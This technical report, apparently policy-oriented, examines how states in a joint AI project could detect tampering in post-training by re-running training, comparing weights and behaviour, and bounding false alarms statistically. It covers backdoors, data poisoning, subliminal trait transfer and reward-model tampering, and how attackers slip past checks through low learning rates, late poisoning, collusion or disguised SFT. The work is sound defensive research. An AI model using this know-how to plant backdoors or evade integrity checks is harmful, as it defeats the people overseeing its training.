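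Mixing chip types had already misled them. In an earlier version of the work, the number of DPO runs outside the spread rose from none to two to four as training got longer, which looked like a trend. When every graph was built on an H200, the numbers were three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim. Mixing chips hardly affected large differences. The distance between the base and SFT models was 0.059 to 0.063 with mixed chips and 0.057 to 0.061 with one type. The choice of chip therefore matters most in borderline cases, which are the ones two suspicious states would argue about.

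*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains where such differences come from. Nvidia's software picks different routines for different generations of chip, and these add numbers in different orders. The units that multiply matrices also round intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations. The chips' ordinary arithmetic units give the same bits on every generation, so the parties could in principle use only those units and fix the order of addition. This would be slow, but one graph of a small model takes less than ten minutes at normal speed, so they might accept the delay.

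The answers can also change with the GPU. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports test accuracies for different GPU versions. In the common 16-bit format BF16, their standard deviation reached about 12 percentage points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and about 2 points on a set of 500 problems.

A state that uses Chinese chips has less evidence. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia chips and on Huawei's Ascend 910. On each chip, they repeated the same prompts while varying the other prompts run alongside them, and measured how much each token's probability varied. The variation was similar on all four chips. It was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. So the Ascend is no noisier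 than the Nvidia chips, but the experiment measured variation within each chip, not how far the Ascend's results differ from Nvidia's.

In practice, the official model, the base and every re-run should be measured on the same type of chip. Each state can measure the full set on its own chips, so neither has to trust the other's machines. They can then compare their conclusions instead of their raw numbers.

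If the official project trained on one type of chip and the second party trained all its re-runs on another, the spread between the re-runs would not include any effect of the difference in chips. No one seems to have published a measurement of how large this effect is inside a model. The parties could measure it by post-training a small model several times on each type of chip.

### How far apart the weights lie

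Whether honest re-runs end up close together in weight space depends on what the seed controls. With LoRA, they can look unrelated. LoRA represents the update as a product of two small matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. $A$ starts from random values and changes little during training, so the updates from runs with different seeds are confined to different, nearly perpendicular sets of directions.

Nikolich and colleagues repeated the same SFT with two seeds and got updates with a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. With the same seed, training on all the answers and training on only the correct ones gave updates with a cosine of 0.996. Yet the runs with different seeds had reached much the same solution, since a model halfway between them worked about as well as either. In a study of models that predict brain activity, *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for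 Brain Encoding* (2026), updates from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.026, but the resulting changes in predictions correlated at 0.934.

A medical imaging study, *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026), found that changing the seed made models differ more than changing the training data did. Models trained on different data with the same seed had a relative distance of 0.21 to 0.39, compared with 1.08 to 1.10 for models trained on the same data with different seeds. A second party that used new seeds to measure the spread among honest re-runs could therefore overlook a complete change of training data. It should repeat LoRA training with the official seed, which makes comparing the weights a far more sensitive test.

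When a project trains all the weights, every run starts from the same point. The clearest evidence on such runs comes from image classifiers. *Model Stock* (2024) fine-tuned one pretrained model with many seeds and found that, within each layer, the updates had nearly equal lengths and the angle between any two was nearly the same, which put the models on a thin shell. Runs would produce this pattern if each ended at a common centre plus a random deviation, because in a space with so many dimensions independent deviations have almost equal lengths and are almost perpendicular.

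If language models behave the same way, a second party could look for a run at an unusual distance from all the others. Suppose that honest runs lie a distance $d$ apart and that tampering shifts one of them by $\delta$ in an unrelated direction. Its distance from the others becomes $\sqrt{d^2 + \delta^2}$. A shift one fifth as large as $d$ increases the distance by only 2%, so it would be noticeable only if the distances between honest runs vary by less than that. The project could check whether they do on a small model before relying on the test.

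A model's weights seem to be better evidence of its base model and general task than of the particular run that produced them. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) describes an earlier study in which 95 fully fine-tuned language models clustered loosely by type of task. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) tested whether a known LoRA update was present in a mixture of several. The test never confused mixtures that contained the update with mixtures that lacked it. But when an independent update for the same base and task replaced it, the best score detected the real one only about half the time, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. An insider who swaps in a separately trained model with the same base and task could therefore be hard to catch from the weights alone, unless the second party has replayed the run exactly.

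### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

RL appears to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training. RL and preference optimization, which they group together, left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15%. They also tested whether separate runs change the same weights. The table gives the share of one run's changed weights that another run also changed. If one run changed fewer weights than the other, the share is for the run that changed fewer.

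| What differed between the runs | Changed in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Seed (DPO) | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Data (DPO) | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and method (DPO and RL) | 59.1% | 23.0% |

Separate runs tend to change the same weights, but this does little to help identify a tampered run. The overlap was no lower with new data than with a new seed, so a run on poisoned data would probably look normal. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found overlap among five RL models that different teams had trained from one 1.5B model, using different data and RL methods. In the block of layers they examined, the changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.43 by chance. They conclude that the base model largely determines which weights RL changes.

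Runs that change the same weights may still change them in different ways. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the updates of two RL models from one base were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. Merging two SFT models produced a higher score on school mathematics problems than the average of the two originals, but merging two RL models produced a lower one. The models came from different projects with different recipes, so honest re-runs of one recipe may be more alike. Still, a second party shouldn't treat perpendicular RL updates as a sign of tampering until it has compared a few re-runs of its own.

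The measured share of weights that RL leaves unchanged depends on the threshold for counting a change. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, Zhu and colleagues report 53.8%, using a threshold scaled to the size of each weight, while Wu and colleagues report 77.4%, using a fixed threshold.

Much of the effect is due to rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a weight $w$ stored in BF16 changes only when the adjustment exceeds roughly $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. One step at a typical RL learning rate moves the weight by about 0.000003, so it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. The training program keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, in which these small steps accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured both formats on a 30B model in five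 RL set-ups and found that far more weights change in the 32-bit copy. Two parties that used different formats could therefore disagree about how many weights the same training had changed. They should agree on one format, preferably 32-bit, because rounding to BF16 could also erase small traces of tampering.

The count could still expose an undeclared stage of training. If the project says that only RL separates two checkpoints and 90% of the BF16 weights differ, someone may have run ordinary SFT in between. But a careful insider could hide the SFT by training on correct answers that the model itself had written. When Mukherjee and colleagues did this, 91% of the weights stayed the same, much as they would after RL.

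## Testing whether a difference is larger than chance

Suppose the second party repeats the post-training once and finds that the official model fails on 53% of a set of jailbreak prompts and the repeated model on 49%. One repeat doesn't show how much the failure rate varies by chance between runs, so the second party can't tell whether 4 points is a large difference. The variation measured in other projects is only a rough guide, because it depends on the recipe, the size of the model and the measure.

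The distance between two models is also symmetric, with $D(\theta_A, \theta_B) = D(\theta_B, \theta_A)$, so the same 4-point difference could come from tampering in the official run or from a mistake in the second party's. The second party may trust its own engineers, but the other member states have no particular reason to believe it over the project.

A third model helps less than one might expect. If the second party repeats the training twice, one of the three distances between the models has to be the smallest, and the model outside that closest pair looks like the odd one out. With three honest runs of the same recipe, the official model will be the odd one out a third of the time.

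### Several trainers and short sub-runs

The closest published test comes from Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, who had a different customer in mind. Their customer pays a cloud company to train a model and worries that the company will plant a backdoor. Their method, Replicate Training To Detect, needs $n$ trainers, of whom at least $h$ are honest:

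1. The customer divides the training into short sub-runs. One company, the primary trainer, does all of them and returns the weights after each.
2. For a random selection of sub-runs, the customer sends the same starting weights, data and settings to the other trainers, who use their own seeds.
3. The customer computes the distance between every two of the $n$ models that come back.
4. The customer sorts these distances and finds the $h(h-1)/2$ neighbouring values with the smallest variance. This tightest cluster should consist of the distances between honest models.
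5. The customer takes the $h-1$ distances from the primary trainer's model that best match the cluster. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares how two sets of numbers are distributed, then gives a p-value. If it is below 0.01, the customer concludes that the primary trainer deviated.

Honestly trained models differ only by chance, so they should all be about equally far apart. A malicious trainer has to teach the model something extra, and if each one teaches something different, the distances to their models vary more.

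In a joint project, the primary trainer would be the official project, and the other trainers could be member states. The member states could do their work after training has finished, as long as the project saved complete checkpoints at the start and end of each sub-run.

Jia and colleagues mostly tested small image classifiers. Each of 15 experiments had eight honest trainers and eight malicious ones, who each planted a backdoor using a different method or trigger. Their test caught all 120 malicious trainers and wrongly accused one of the 120 honest ones, an accuracy of 99.6%. Some backdoors were deliberately weak and worked only slightly more often than chance, so that a drop in the model's ordinary accuracy wouldn't reveal them.

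Searching each model separately did much worse. Neural Cleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct a trigger from a finished model, missed half of the backdoored models when the attacker used a learning rate 100 times lower on the poisoned data.

The choice of distance matters when the attacker knows about the test. A low learning rate also keeps the attacker's weights close to the starting point, so the distance between weights could no longer reliably separate honest from malicious models. The main experiments instead used Zest, which compares how models behave. It hides parts of an image, records how the model's answer changes, and summarises the pattern across many images. Some attackers trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one on such images. This brought the models closer to the honest cluster but not into it, even when the attackers knew exactly which images the customer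 would use.

### Why the sub-runs are short

Every training step adds a little chance variation, such as from the order of the examples. If these variations were independent, the spread between honest runs would grow with the square root of the number of steps. Cutting a sub-run from 2,000 steps to 20 would then shrink that spread tenfold, while a single poisoned step inside it would still change the model just as much. With a single step on the same batch, the only remaining variation would come from differences in hardware and software.

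In practice, the length of the sub-run mattered less than this simple model predicts. Jia and colleagues tried sub-runs from 400 to 4,000 steps, and the distances between honest models hardly changed. The learning rate and the starting point had larger effects. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the honest distances vary so much that the method could no longer find the right cluster. Accuracy also fell to 74% for a sub-run that started from random weights, where the first few batches can send a model in quite different directions. Post-training should be easier to check in this respect because it starts from an already trained model.

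Chang and colleagues matched the official OLMo 2 1B much more closely when they restarted DPO from the official SFT checkpoint, which is the best reason to use short stretches of training for language models.

However, restarting can't reveal a backdoor already in the official checkpoint, because every trainer inherits it and the distances look normal. Jia and colleagues treat this limitation as an advantage, since it keeps a company from being blamed for something that happened earlier. For a member state, a clean result clears only the sub-runs that were repeated.

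### Who the trainers have to be

Honest trainers don't need to be in the majority, as long as the malicious ones act separately. About six honest trainers were enough for over 95% accuracy, whether there were eight or 22 trainers in total. With fewer than six, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has too little data. In an experiment with five trainers, it gave p-values of around 0.2 even for backdoored models. A different outlier test got every case right with five trainers, but its threshold had been chosen to fit those results.

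The method can fail if trainers collude. When several plant the same backdoor, their models are close together and can form a tight cluster of their own. In one experiment, three trainers each did the same job five times, and one returned the same backdoored model every time. The method still caught it, because ten of the 15 models were honest. If two of the three trainers had been working together, the method might well have flagged the honest one.

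A project with three members could use the same method, but at least two of them would need to be independent and honest. States that share an intelligence service's tools or install the same altered training library should count as one trainer.

### What was found for language models

There is little evidence for language models. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to sort news articles by topic. With three honest trainers and two malicious ones, the method classified all five trainers correctly. But Zest works only for models that choose from a fixed list of labels, and in 2025 Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable distance for models that write text.

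The prompt-by-prompt refusal patterns that Chang and colleagues compared or the feature graphs that Chen and colleagues built might serve as one. Apparently no one has published a test of either with this method.

*OVIG* later adapted the method to Qwen3-4B and tested it much more harshly, with one attacker and six honest trainers. The attacker picked 100 places where the model's two most likely next words were almost tied, and tried to make the second one win. Without any check, this worked in 86% of cases. When the attacker weakened the change just enough to pass the check, it still worked in 64%. Flipping a near tie is a far smaller change than planting a backdoor, and *OVIG* was comparing the method with its own, which allowed none of the changes. Still, the 99.6% from image models can't be assumed to hold for a model that writes text.

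### The cost of repeating some of the sub-runs

If a run of $T$ steps is divided into sub-runs of $L$ steps, and the parties repeat $m$ of them, then

$$\text{share of steps covered} = \frac{mL}{T}, \qquad \text{extra training} = \frac{mL}{T}\,(n-1)$$

One of the image-model runs had 45 sub-runs. The table shows what different plans would cost, excluding the small cost of computing the distances.

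| Trainers, including the official one | Sub-runs repeated | Steps covered | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 of 45 | 20% | 40% |
| 3, each doing every job five times | 9 of 45 | 20% | 280% |
| 7 | 9 of 45 | 20% | 120% |
| 7 | 45 of 45 | 100% | 600% |

The 40% plan is too small for the statistical test, which needs about six honest trainers. The 120% plan is more realistic. For the 32B Olmo 3 Instruct model, it would take about 8,600 GPU-hours and cost $13,000 to $26,000.

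If only one step is bad, repeating 20% of the steps gives only a 20% chance of checking it. Jia and colleagues argue that the danger is smaller than this suggests, because later training tends to erase a backdoor planted early and the attacker they consider doesn't know when training will end. But an insider knows the schedule and can wait until near the end to plant a backdoor. The parties should therefore always repeat the last sub-run and choose the others at random.

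### How many re-runs a guarantee takes

The second party may prefer to repeat the whole post-training $k$ times by itself. It then needs to know how often an honest official model would look unusual by chance. Chen and colleagues proved a proposition that answers this regardless of how the models or distances are distributed.

Let $R_0$ be the official model and $R_1, \dots, R_k$ the re-runs, with $k$ at least 2. Call a model an outlier if it lies further from every other model than any two of the others lie from each other. For model $a$, this means

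$$d(R_a, R_x) > d(R_u, R_v) \quad \text{for all } x \neq a \text{ and all } u, v \neq a$$

Two models can't both be outliers. Suppose $a$ and $c$ were, and take any third model $g$. Then $d(R_a, R_g)$ would have to be larger than $d(R_c, R_g)$ because $a$ is an outlier, and smaller because $c$ is one, which is impossible.

If nobody tampered, the official model is just one more run of the same recipe. Exchanging its label with that of any re-run would make no difference to the probabilities, a property that statisticians call exchangeability. Each of the $k+1$ models therefore has the same probability $p$ of being the outlier. Since at most one of them can be, these probabilities add up to at most 1:

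$$(k+1)\,p \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

| Re-runs | Pairs of re-runs | Highest chance that an honest official model is the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 36 | 10% |
| 19 | 171 | 5% |
| 99 | 4,851 | 1% |

Reaching the conventional 5% therefore takes 19 re-runs. The 171 distances between pairs of those re-runs can't be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because a single odd run affects every distance that involves it. Counting them separately would wrongly give 1/172, or about 0.6%.

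A larger gap doesn't strengthen the guarantee either. Chen and colleagues found a gap of 17.8 standard deviations between base and SFT models, but with four SFT runs they could guarantee only that the chance of a false alarm was at most 1 in 5. They later made 20 runs to lower that limit to 1 in 21. A gap that large after four runs would reasonably convince an engineer, but an accused state could reasonably object that four runs are too few to show how unusual an honest run can be.

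Chen and colleagues had to assume that the base model behaves like one more run. They admit this isn't literally true, because every run starts from the base model. The assumption fits an official model better, because an official model that hasn't been tampered with is another run of the recipe.

The second party can also use a less strict rule with the same guarantee, which is to check whether the official model has the largest average distance to all the others. Only one of the $k+1$ models can have the largest average, so the chance that an untampered official model has it is again at most $1/(k+1)$. Any outlier under the strict rule also has the largest average, so this rule catches all the tampering that the strict rule catches and some that the strict rule misses.

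The same reasoning applies to Replicate Training To Detect. Each honest trainer was compared with only seven other honest trainers, which by itself can't guarantee a false accusation rate below 1 in 8. The measured rate was far lower, at 1 in 120, but it was measured on particular image models, and the test's 0.01 threshold doesn't guarantee a similar rate elsewhere.

### The price of 19 re-runs

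Nineteen re-runs would cost the following, based on the GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues report for the 32B Olmo 3 models and the rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

| Repeated 19 times | GPU-hours | Share of the base model's | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SFT and DPO only | 27,018 | 2.4% | $41,000–$81,000 |
| Instruct, all stages | 135,432 | 12% | $203,000–$406,000 |
| Think, all stages | 1,834,659 | 164% | $2.8 million–$5.5 million |

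In these figures, the shared SFT on reasoning examples is part of the base. If the second party also repeats that stage, the shares for the complete re-runs rise to 43% for Instruct and 197% for Think.

The full test is affordable for an ordinary instruction-following model. For a reasoning model, it costs more than making the base model did, so the second party loses the saving that made repeating only the post-training attractive. For a frontier model, it is infeasible. The earlier estimate for a model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations of RL was $210 million to $420 million per run, so 19 runs would cost $4 billion to $8 billion.

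### Getting by with fewer

The usual way to need fewer runs is to assume that honest results follow a normal distribution. Suppose the second party measures one number, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeed. Its $k$ re-runs have an average $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation $s$. The official model's result $x_A$ is then unusual at the 5% level if

$$|x_A - \bar{x}| > t\, s\, \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{k}}$$

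where $t$ comes from the $t$-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The last column below uses a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which is what Chang and colleagues found for jailbreaks in small models.

| Re-runs | Standard deviations needed | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | 33 points |
| 3 | 5.0 | 10 points |
| 4 | 3.6 | 7 points |
| 9 | 2.4 | 5 points |
| 19 | 2.2 | 5 points |

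Going from two re-runs to four improves the test far more than going from nine to 19, which adds very little. Four or five re-runs are therefore a sensible minimum for a state that accepts the assumption of a normal distribution. But four runs are too few to show whether that assumption holds. If an honest run occasionally goes badly wrong, large differences will be more common than the normal distribution predicts.

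Replaying sub-runs offers another saving and doesn't require a normal distribution. Four replays of one sub-run give a false alarm at most 20% of the time. This limit holds for each sub-run, regardless of what happened in earlier ones, if the official run drew fresh random choices in each sub-run and every replay starts from the official checkpoint. Two alarms in two sub-runs would then happen by chance at most 4% of the time, and five or more alarms in nine sub-runs at most 2% of the time.

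Replaying nine of the 45 sub-runs four times takes 80% as much computing as one complete re-run. For the 32B Think model, this is about 77,000 GPU-hours instead of 1.8 million. But the test works only when the tampering continues through much of the training, as it would if an insider had mixed undeclared examples into all of the SFT data or altered the reward throughout RL. An insider who poisons one step would cause at most one alarm, which the second party would have to dismiss as chance.

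*OVIG* takes this further by comparing a great many very short stretches of training. The auditor replays them with the declared data and seeds, so if the training was honest, any differences come only from rounding. Its developers measured these differences on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and set a threshold from the first 100 training steps. The threshold wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps. They then tripled it for use in practice.

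This gives a much lower false-alarm rate than 19 re-runs could guarantee, with far less computing. In a calculation based on training one small component of a 4B model, having a committee of five replay 5% of the training in stretches of 2,000 steps raised the total computing by 14.3%. However, the parties have to assume that later honest steps resemble the ones they used to set the threshold. This was mostly true in the tests. In the worst case, a threshold set on mathematical problems rejected 1.1% of honest stretches on general instructions, even after the threshold was tripled. The committee also needs an honest majority, so a project with two members who distrust each other would still need outsiders.

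### When the runs aren't interchangeable

The limit of $1/(k+1)$ fails if something other than tampering sets the official run apart. Suppose the project trained on one type of chip and the second party did all 19 re-runs on another. If the chips produce even slightly different models, the official model could be the outlier every time. The chance of a false alarm would then be close to 100%, and more re-runs would make the wrong conclusion look stronger.

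Measuring the models on different chips can cause the same problem, as Chen and colleagues found with their feature graphs. Differences in software, such as another version of the training library, can cause it too. So can the project's choice of which model to release. If it trained three models and released the best, the official model isn't an ordinary run, and a fair comparison would use the best model from each of 19 groups of three re-runs, or 57 re-runs in all. The second party's own errors can also spoil the comparison. For instance, the fault in the shuffling code that made supposedly different seeds use the same order of examples would make its re-runs too much alike, and any honest model from elsewhere would stand out.

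The simplest solution is to do the re-runs on the same type of chip and with the same software as the project used, but any alteration to that software would then affect the re-runs too.

If the two sides can't use the same equipment, each could do four re-runs on its own and measure how far they end up from the base model. Another part of the proposition by Chen and colleagues covers this case. If the equipment makes no difference, the chance that all four distances from one side are larger than all four from the other is at most

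$$\frac{2 \times 4! \times 4!}{8!} = \frac{1}{35}$$

or about 3%. This takes eight runs instead of 19, but it answers a different question. A clear separation would show that training at the two sites gives different results, which could be due to the chips or to altered software. It wouldn't reveal an insider who edited only the official weights. For that, the official model has to be compared with re-runs from its own site.

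### False alarms over many tests

A 5% risk of a false alarm may be acceptable for one test, but a joint project will probably run more than one. With $N$ independent tests at 5% risk each, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^N$.

| Tests | Chance of at least one false alarm | Re-runs per test to keep the overall risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 3 (SFT, DPO and RL of one model) | 14% | 59 |
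| 10 (ten releases) | 40% | 199 |
| 30 (three stages of ten releases) | 79% | 599 |

The last column divides the 5% among the tests, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% even if the tests aren't independent. This guarantee soon becomes impractical as the number of tests grows. A project that releases ten models should expect an honest one to fail the ordinary test at some point, so the members should agree beforehand that one failure leads to an investigation, not an accusation.

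Testing many behaviours creates the same problem on a larger scale. If the second party tested each of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts that Chang and colleagues used at the 5% level, it could expect about 160 false alarms from an honest model. It can avoid this by choosing a single distance that covers all the prompts before it looks at the results. The proof works for any symmetric distance, so the second party could use the largest difference on any single prompt, which would detect a model that behaves normally on all prompts but one.

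If the official model fails a test and then fails again against another 19 re-runs, the two 5% chances of a false alarm can't be multiplied to give 0.25%, because both tests use the same official model. If it came from an unusual but honest run, it will look unusual against any set of re-runs. Putting all 38 re-runs into one test lowers the limit only to 1 in 39, or 2.6%. Replaying sub-runs that nobody has checked yet is more informative, because the official run made new random choices in each of them.

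## Tampering that a re-run does not reveal

A re-run can match the official model on every measure even if the official model has a backdoor. This happens when the second party's model has the same backdoor or when none of the tests trigger it.

### A tampered base model

Both models start from the same base weights, so the re-run doesn't repeat any of the pretraining. An insider who tampered with pretraining wouldn't have needed to control much of the text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, each with at most a few hundred poisoned documents. They were trying to plant a simple backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 were at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20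 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13B models' training text, though a subtler behaviour might take more documents.

It is less clear whether such a backdoor survives post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but when they continued training some poisoned 6.9B models on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a different rate in each model.

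Banerjee and Aarne consider the earlier evidence inconclusive. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive safety training and were more likely to do so in larger models, but they had planted the backdoors after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues, also in 2024, planted a gibberish backdoor during pretraining and found that it survived both SFT and DPO. But their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had trained on less text than is usual for their size. Banerjee and Aarne also cite later work suggesting that investigators can catch such models more easily by examining their activations, since simple probes (small classifiers that read the activations) can detect sleeper agents.

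If a backdoor in the base survives in both models, comparing them does not reveal it. The comparison would help only if the backdoor survived one run and faded in the other, and somebody then used the trigger.

Re-runs that start from the same base model agree largely because of that base, so their agreement is less reassuring than it may seem. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained model from each of 75 pretraining runs and tried to match it with a second model from the same run, post-trained with a different seed. They compared which jailbreaks worked on each model and found the right match all 75 times. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they found it 98% of the time. The same method identified the pretraining data in only 24 of 50 attempts, so it is much better at identifying a model's pretraining run than the data used in that run.

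The pattern is benign, and a backdoor may not persist the way refusal habits do. Chang and colleagues also tested only one post-training recipe. But their result means two re-runs will probably agree closely whether or not someone tampered with the base. It also lets the second party confirm, using few resources, that the official model came from the declared base rather than another pretraining run.

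To check the base itself, the second party has to look at pretraining. Suppose an insider scattered 250 undeclared documents at random through the training text, and the second party exactly replays a random share $f$ of the steps. The probability that the replayed steps include at least one of the documents is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^{250}$$

Replaying 1% of the pretraining steps gives a 92% chance of catching undeclared poisoned documents. For the 32B Olmo 3 model, this would take about 10,500 GPU-hours and cost $16,000 to $32,000. The replay doesn't make the two models any harder to compare, because it changes neither run. However, it works only if the project made its pretraining exactly repeatable. The chance is also much lower if all the documents were in a few neighbouring steps, and a replay can't catch poison in the declared text.

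Filtering the declared text offers only limited protection. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker needs to plant a thousand times as many. Those documents would still make up only about 0.0003% of the text for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens.

The second party could instead post-train a different base model, such as a public one. Somebody might have poisoned that one too, but probably not with the same trigger. Using a different base makes the comparison much coarser, but repeating the project's own pretraining would hardly be better. In the 1B models, jailbreak patterns differed almost as much between two pretraining runs on the same data as between runs on different data. A state that wants an independent base therefore loses little by using an existing model instead of repeating the pretraining.

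### Poisoned data that both sides use

An exact replay does not flag harmful data that the project declared, so *ReplayAudit* excludes such data from its scope. A re-run with the same recipe trains the model on that data again. A large data set offers little protection. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests.

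Auditing the data is more promising in post-training than in pretraining because the data sets are much smaller. Chang and colleagues used about 866,000 SFT examples. Suppose an insider needs to get 250 poisoned examples past a filter, a number borrowed from pretraining as an illustration. If the filter catches a share $q$ of the poisoned examples, the insider has to submit $250/(1-q)$.

| Poison the filter catches | Examples the insider must submit | Share of the SFT data |
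|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0.03% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 2.9% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 29% |

Nobody has a filter that catches most well-disguised poison. With such a filter, somebody would surely notice if more than a quarter of the data came from one engineer and most of it failed. Banerjee and Aarne know of no method for detecting several of the subtler kinds of poison, and they cite an experiment in which defenders missed poisoned data even though they knew exactly what it was meant to do. Filters also flag clean examples, and a false alarm rate of 1% would leave the second party with about 8,700 of them to review.

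People could read all 866,000 examples. At a minute each, this would take about 14,400 hours, or eight people working for a year. That is a lot for an ordinary company but not for a state with a serious suspicion. The readers would do best to start with the examples most relevant to that suspicion, such as code for government systems.

An audit by itself does not reduce comparability. If it finds suspicious examples, the second party can train one model with them and one without, and compare the two. This comparison would be much more sensitive than one between different recipes, because the two models would have the same base and almost the same recipe.

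The more thorough remedy is for the second party to write its own data, which leaves out any poison in the official data without anyone having to recognise it. The serious drawback is that a difference caused by tampering could then be hidden among hundreds of innocent ones, since replacing only the safety examples lowered the correlation between refusal patterns to 0.558.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

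Developers often have an existing model, called a teacher, write training examples for a new one. The teacher can pass on traits that someone auditing the examples would not see. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original demonstration by Cloud and colleagues from 2025. A teacher instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats as well.

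According to Banerjee and Aarne, this works only if both models come from the same base. A joint project may well meet this condition by using an earlier version of its own model as the teacher. The second party's re-run starts from that base too, so the resulting model could pick up the same trait from the same data.

However, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues studied it in openly available models and found it only with LoRA at some settings, not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one experiment, a model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13% when there was none, compared with 9% before training.

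A project that trains all the weights therefore seems less vulnerable to this route. But Cloud and colleagues also got the effect reliably in OpenAI's commercial models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them. The effect also depends on the system prompt, so if a trait appears only under the instructions that one ministry uses, the second party has to include those instructions in its tests.

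The remedy is to have a teacher with a different base rewrite the data. The new teacher has its own style and makes its own mistakes, so the finished models will differ even if nobody tampered. Rewriting could also be expensive, since generating the data for Olmo 3 took more electricity than all the final training runs. The second party could limit both problems by rewriting only the data relevant to its suspicion. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record which model wrote each synthetic example. Without that record, it would be hard to know which data to rewrite.

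### A shared reward model and shared software

In RL, the official model and the re-run both learn to produce whatever earns a high reward. If an insider trained the reward model to give slightly higher scores to answers that suit one member state, both would learn to give such answers.

The second party can train its own reward model on its own people's judgements. Before using that model for any training, it should use it to score the answers already in the official RL log. The two reward models may use different scales, so investigators should compare how each ranks several answers to the same prompt. Reward models that nobody has tampered with will often disagree too, but investigators can look for subjects on which the official one consistently favours one kind of answer. This takes little computing, and it leaves the official run and the re-run as comparable as before.

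Repeating RL with the new reward model is a stronger test because it shows how the official reward changed the model. But two reward models will score length, tone and caution differently, as well as politics, so the finished models will differ in all of these. There is no good measurement of how much.

Shared software is easier to replace. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run on different hardware and software, the two new models had a correlation of 0.839 with the original and 0.851 with each other, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Changing the training software and chips therefore seems to weaken a comparison of the models' behaviour very little, although it usually rules out an exact replay.

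The second party should also avoid relying on the project's own testing software. An insider might, for example, have altered the program that decides whether an answer is a refusal so that it hides the difference investigators are looking for. Chang and colleagues checked their first judge with a second one from a different developer. Using another judge does not make the two models' results less comparable, because each judge marks the answers of both models.

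When re-runs are cheap, a good plan is to replace one shared input at a time. One re-run could use new SFT data, another a new teacher and a third a new reward model. A difference would then point to a particular input, which it wouldn't if the second party replaced them all at once. A state could afford this for a model like the 32B Olmo 3 Instruct, though it would have to repeat each version several times to learn how much the results vary.

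### Behaviour too rare to move an average

Suppose the second party has a clean model, and the official model has a backdoor that makes it comply with one request in a million that it should refuse. Even if the test happens to include that request, the usual measures won't reveal the backdoor.

To see why, let the two models be identical on all $N$ test prompts except $m$, on which the clean model never fails and the official model always does. If the failure rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across prompts, the correlation between the models is about

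$$r \approx 1 - \frac{m}{2N\sigma^2}$$

With $m = 1$, $N$ = 1,000,000 and $\sigma = 0.4$, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.999997. For honest re-runs of the 1B models, the correlation fell short of 1 by 0.016, about 5,000 times as much. The average failure rate would rise by 0.0001 percentage points, while its standard deviation between honest runs is 2.1 points.

A test of ordinary size probably wouldn't include a prompt that sets off the backdoor. If the second party drew 3,212 prompts at random, it would have a 0.3% chance of including one. It would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance.

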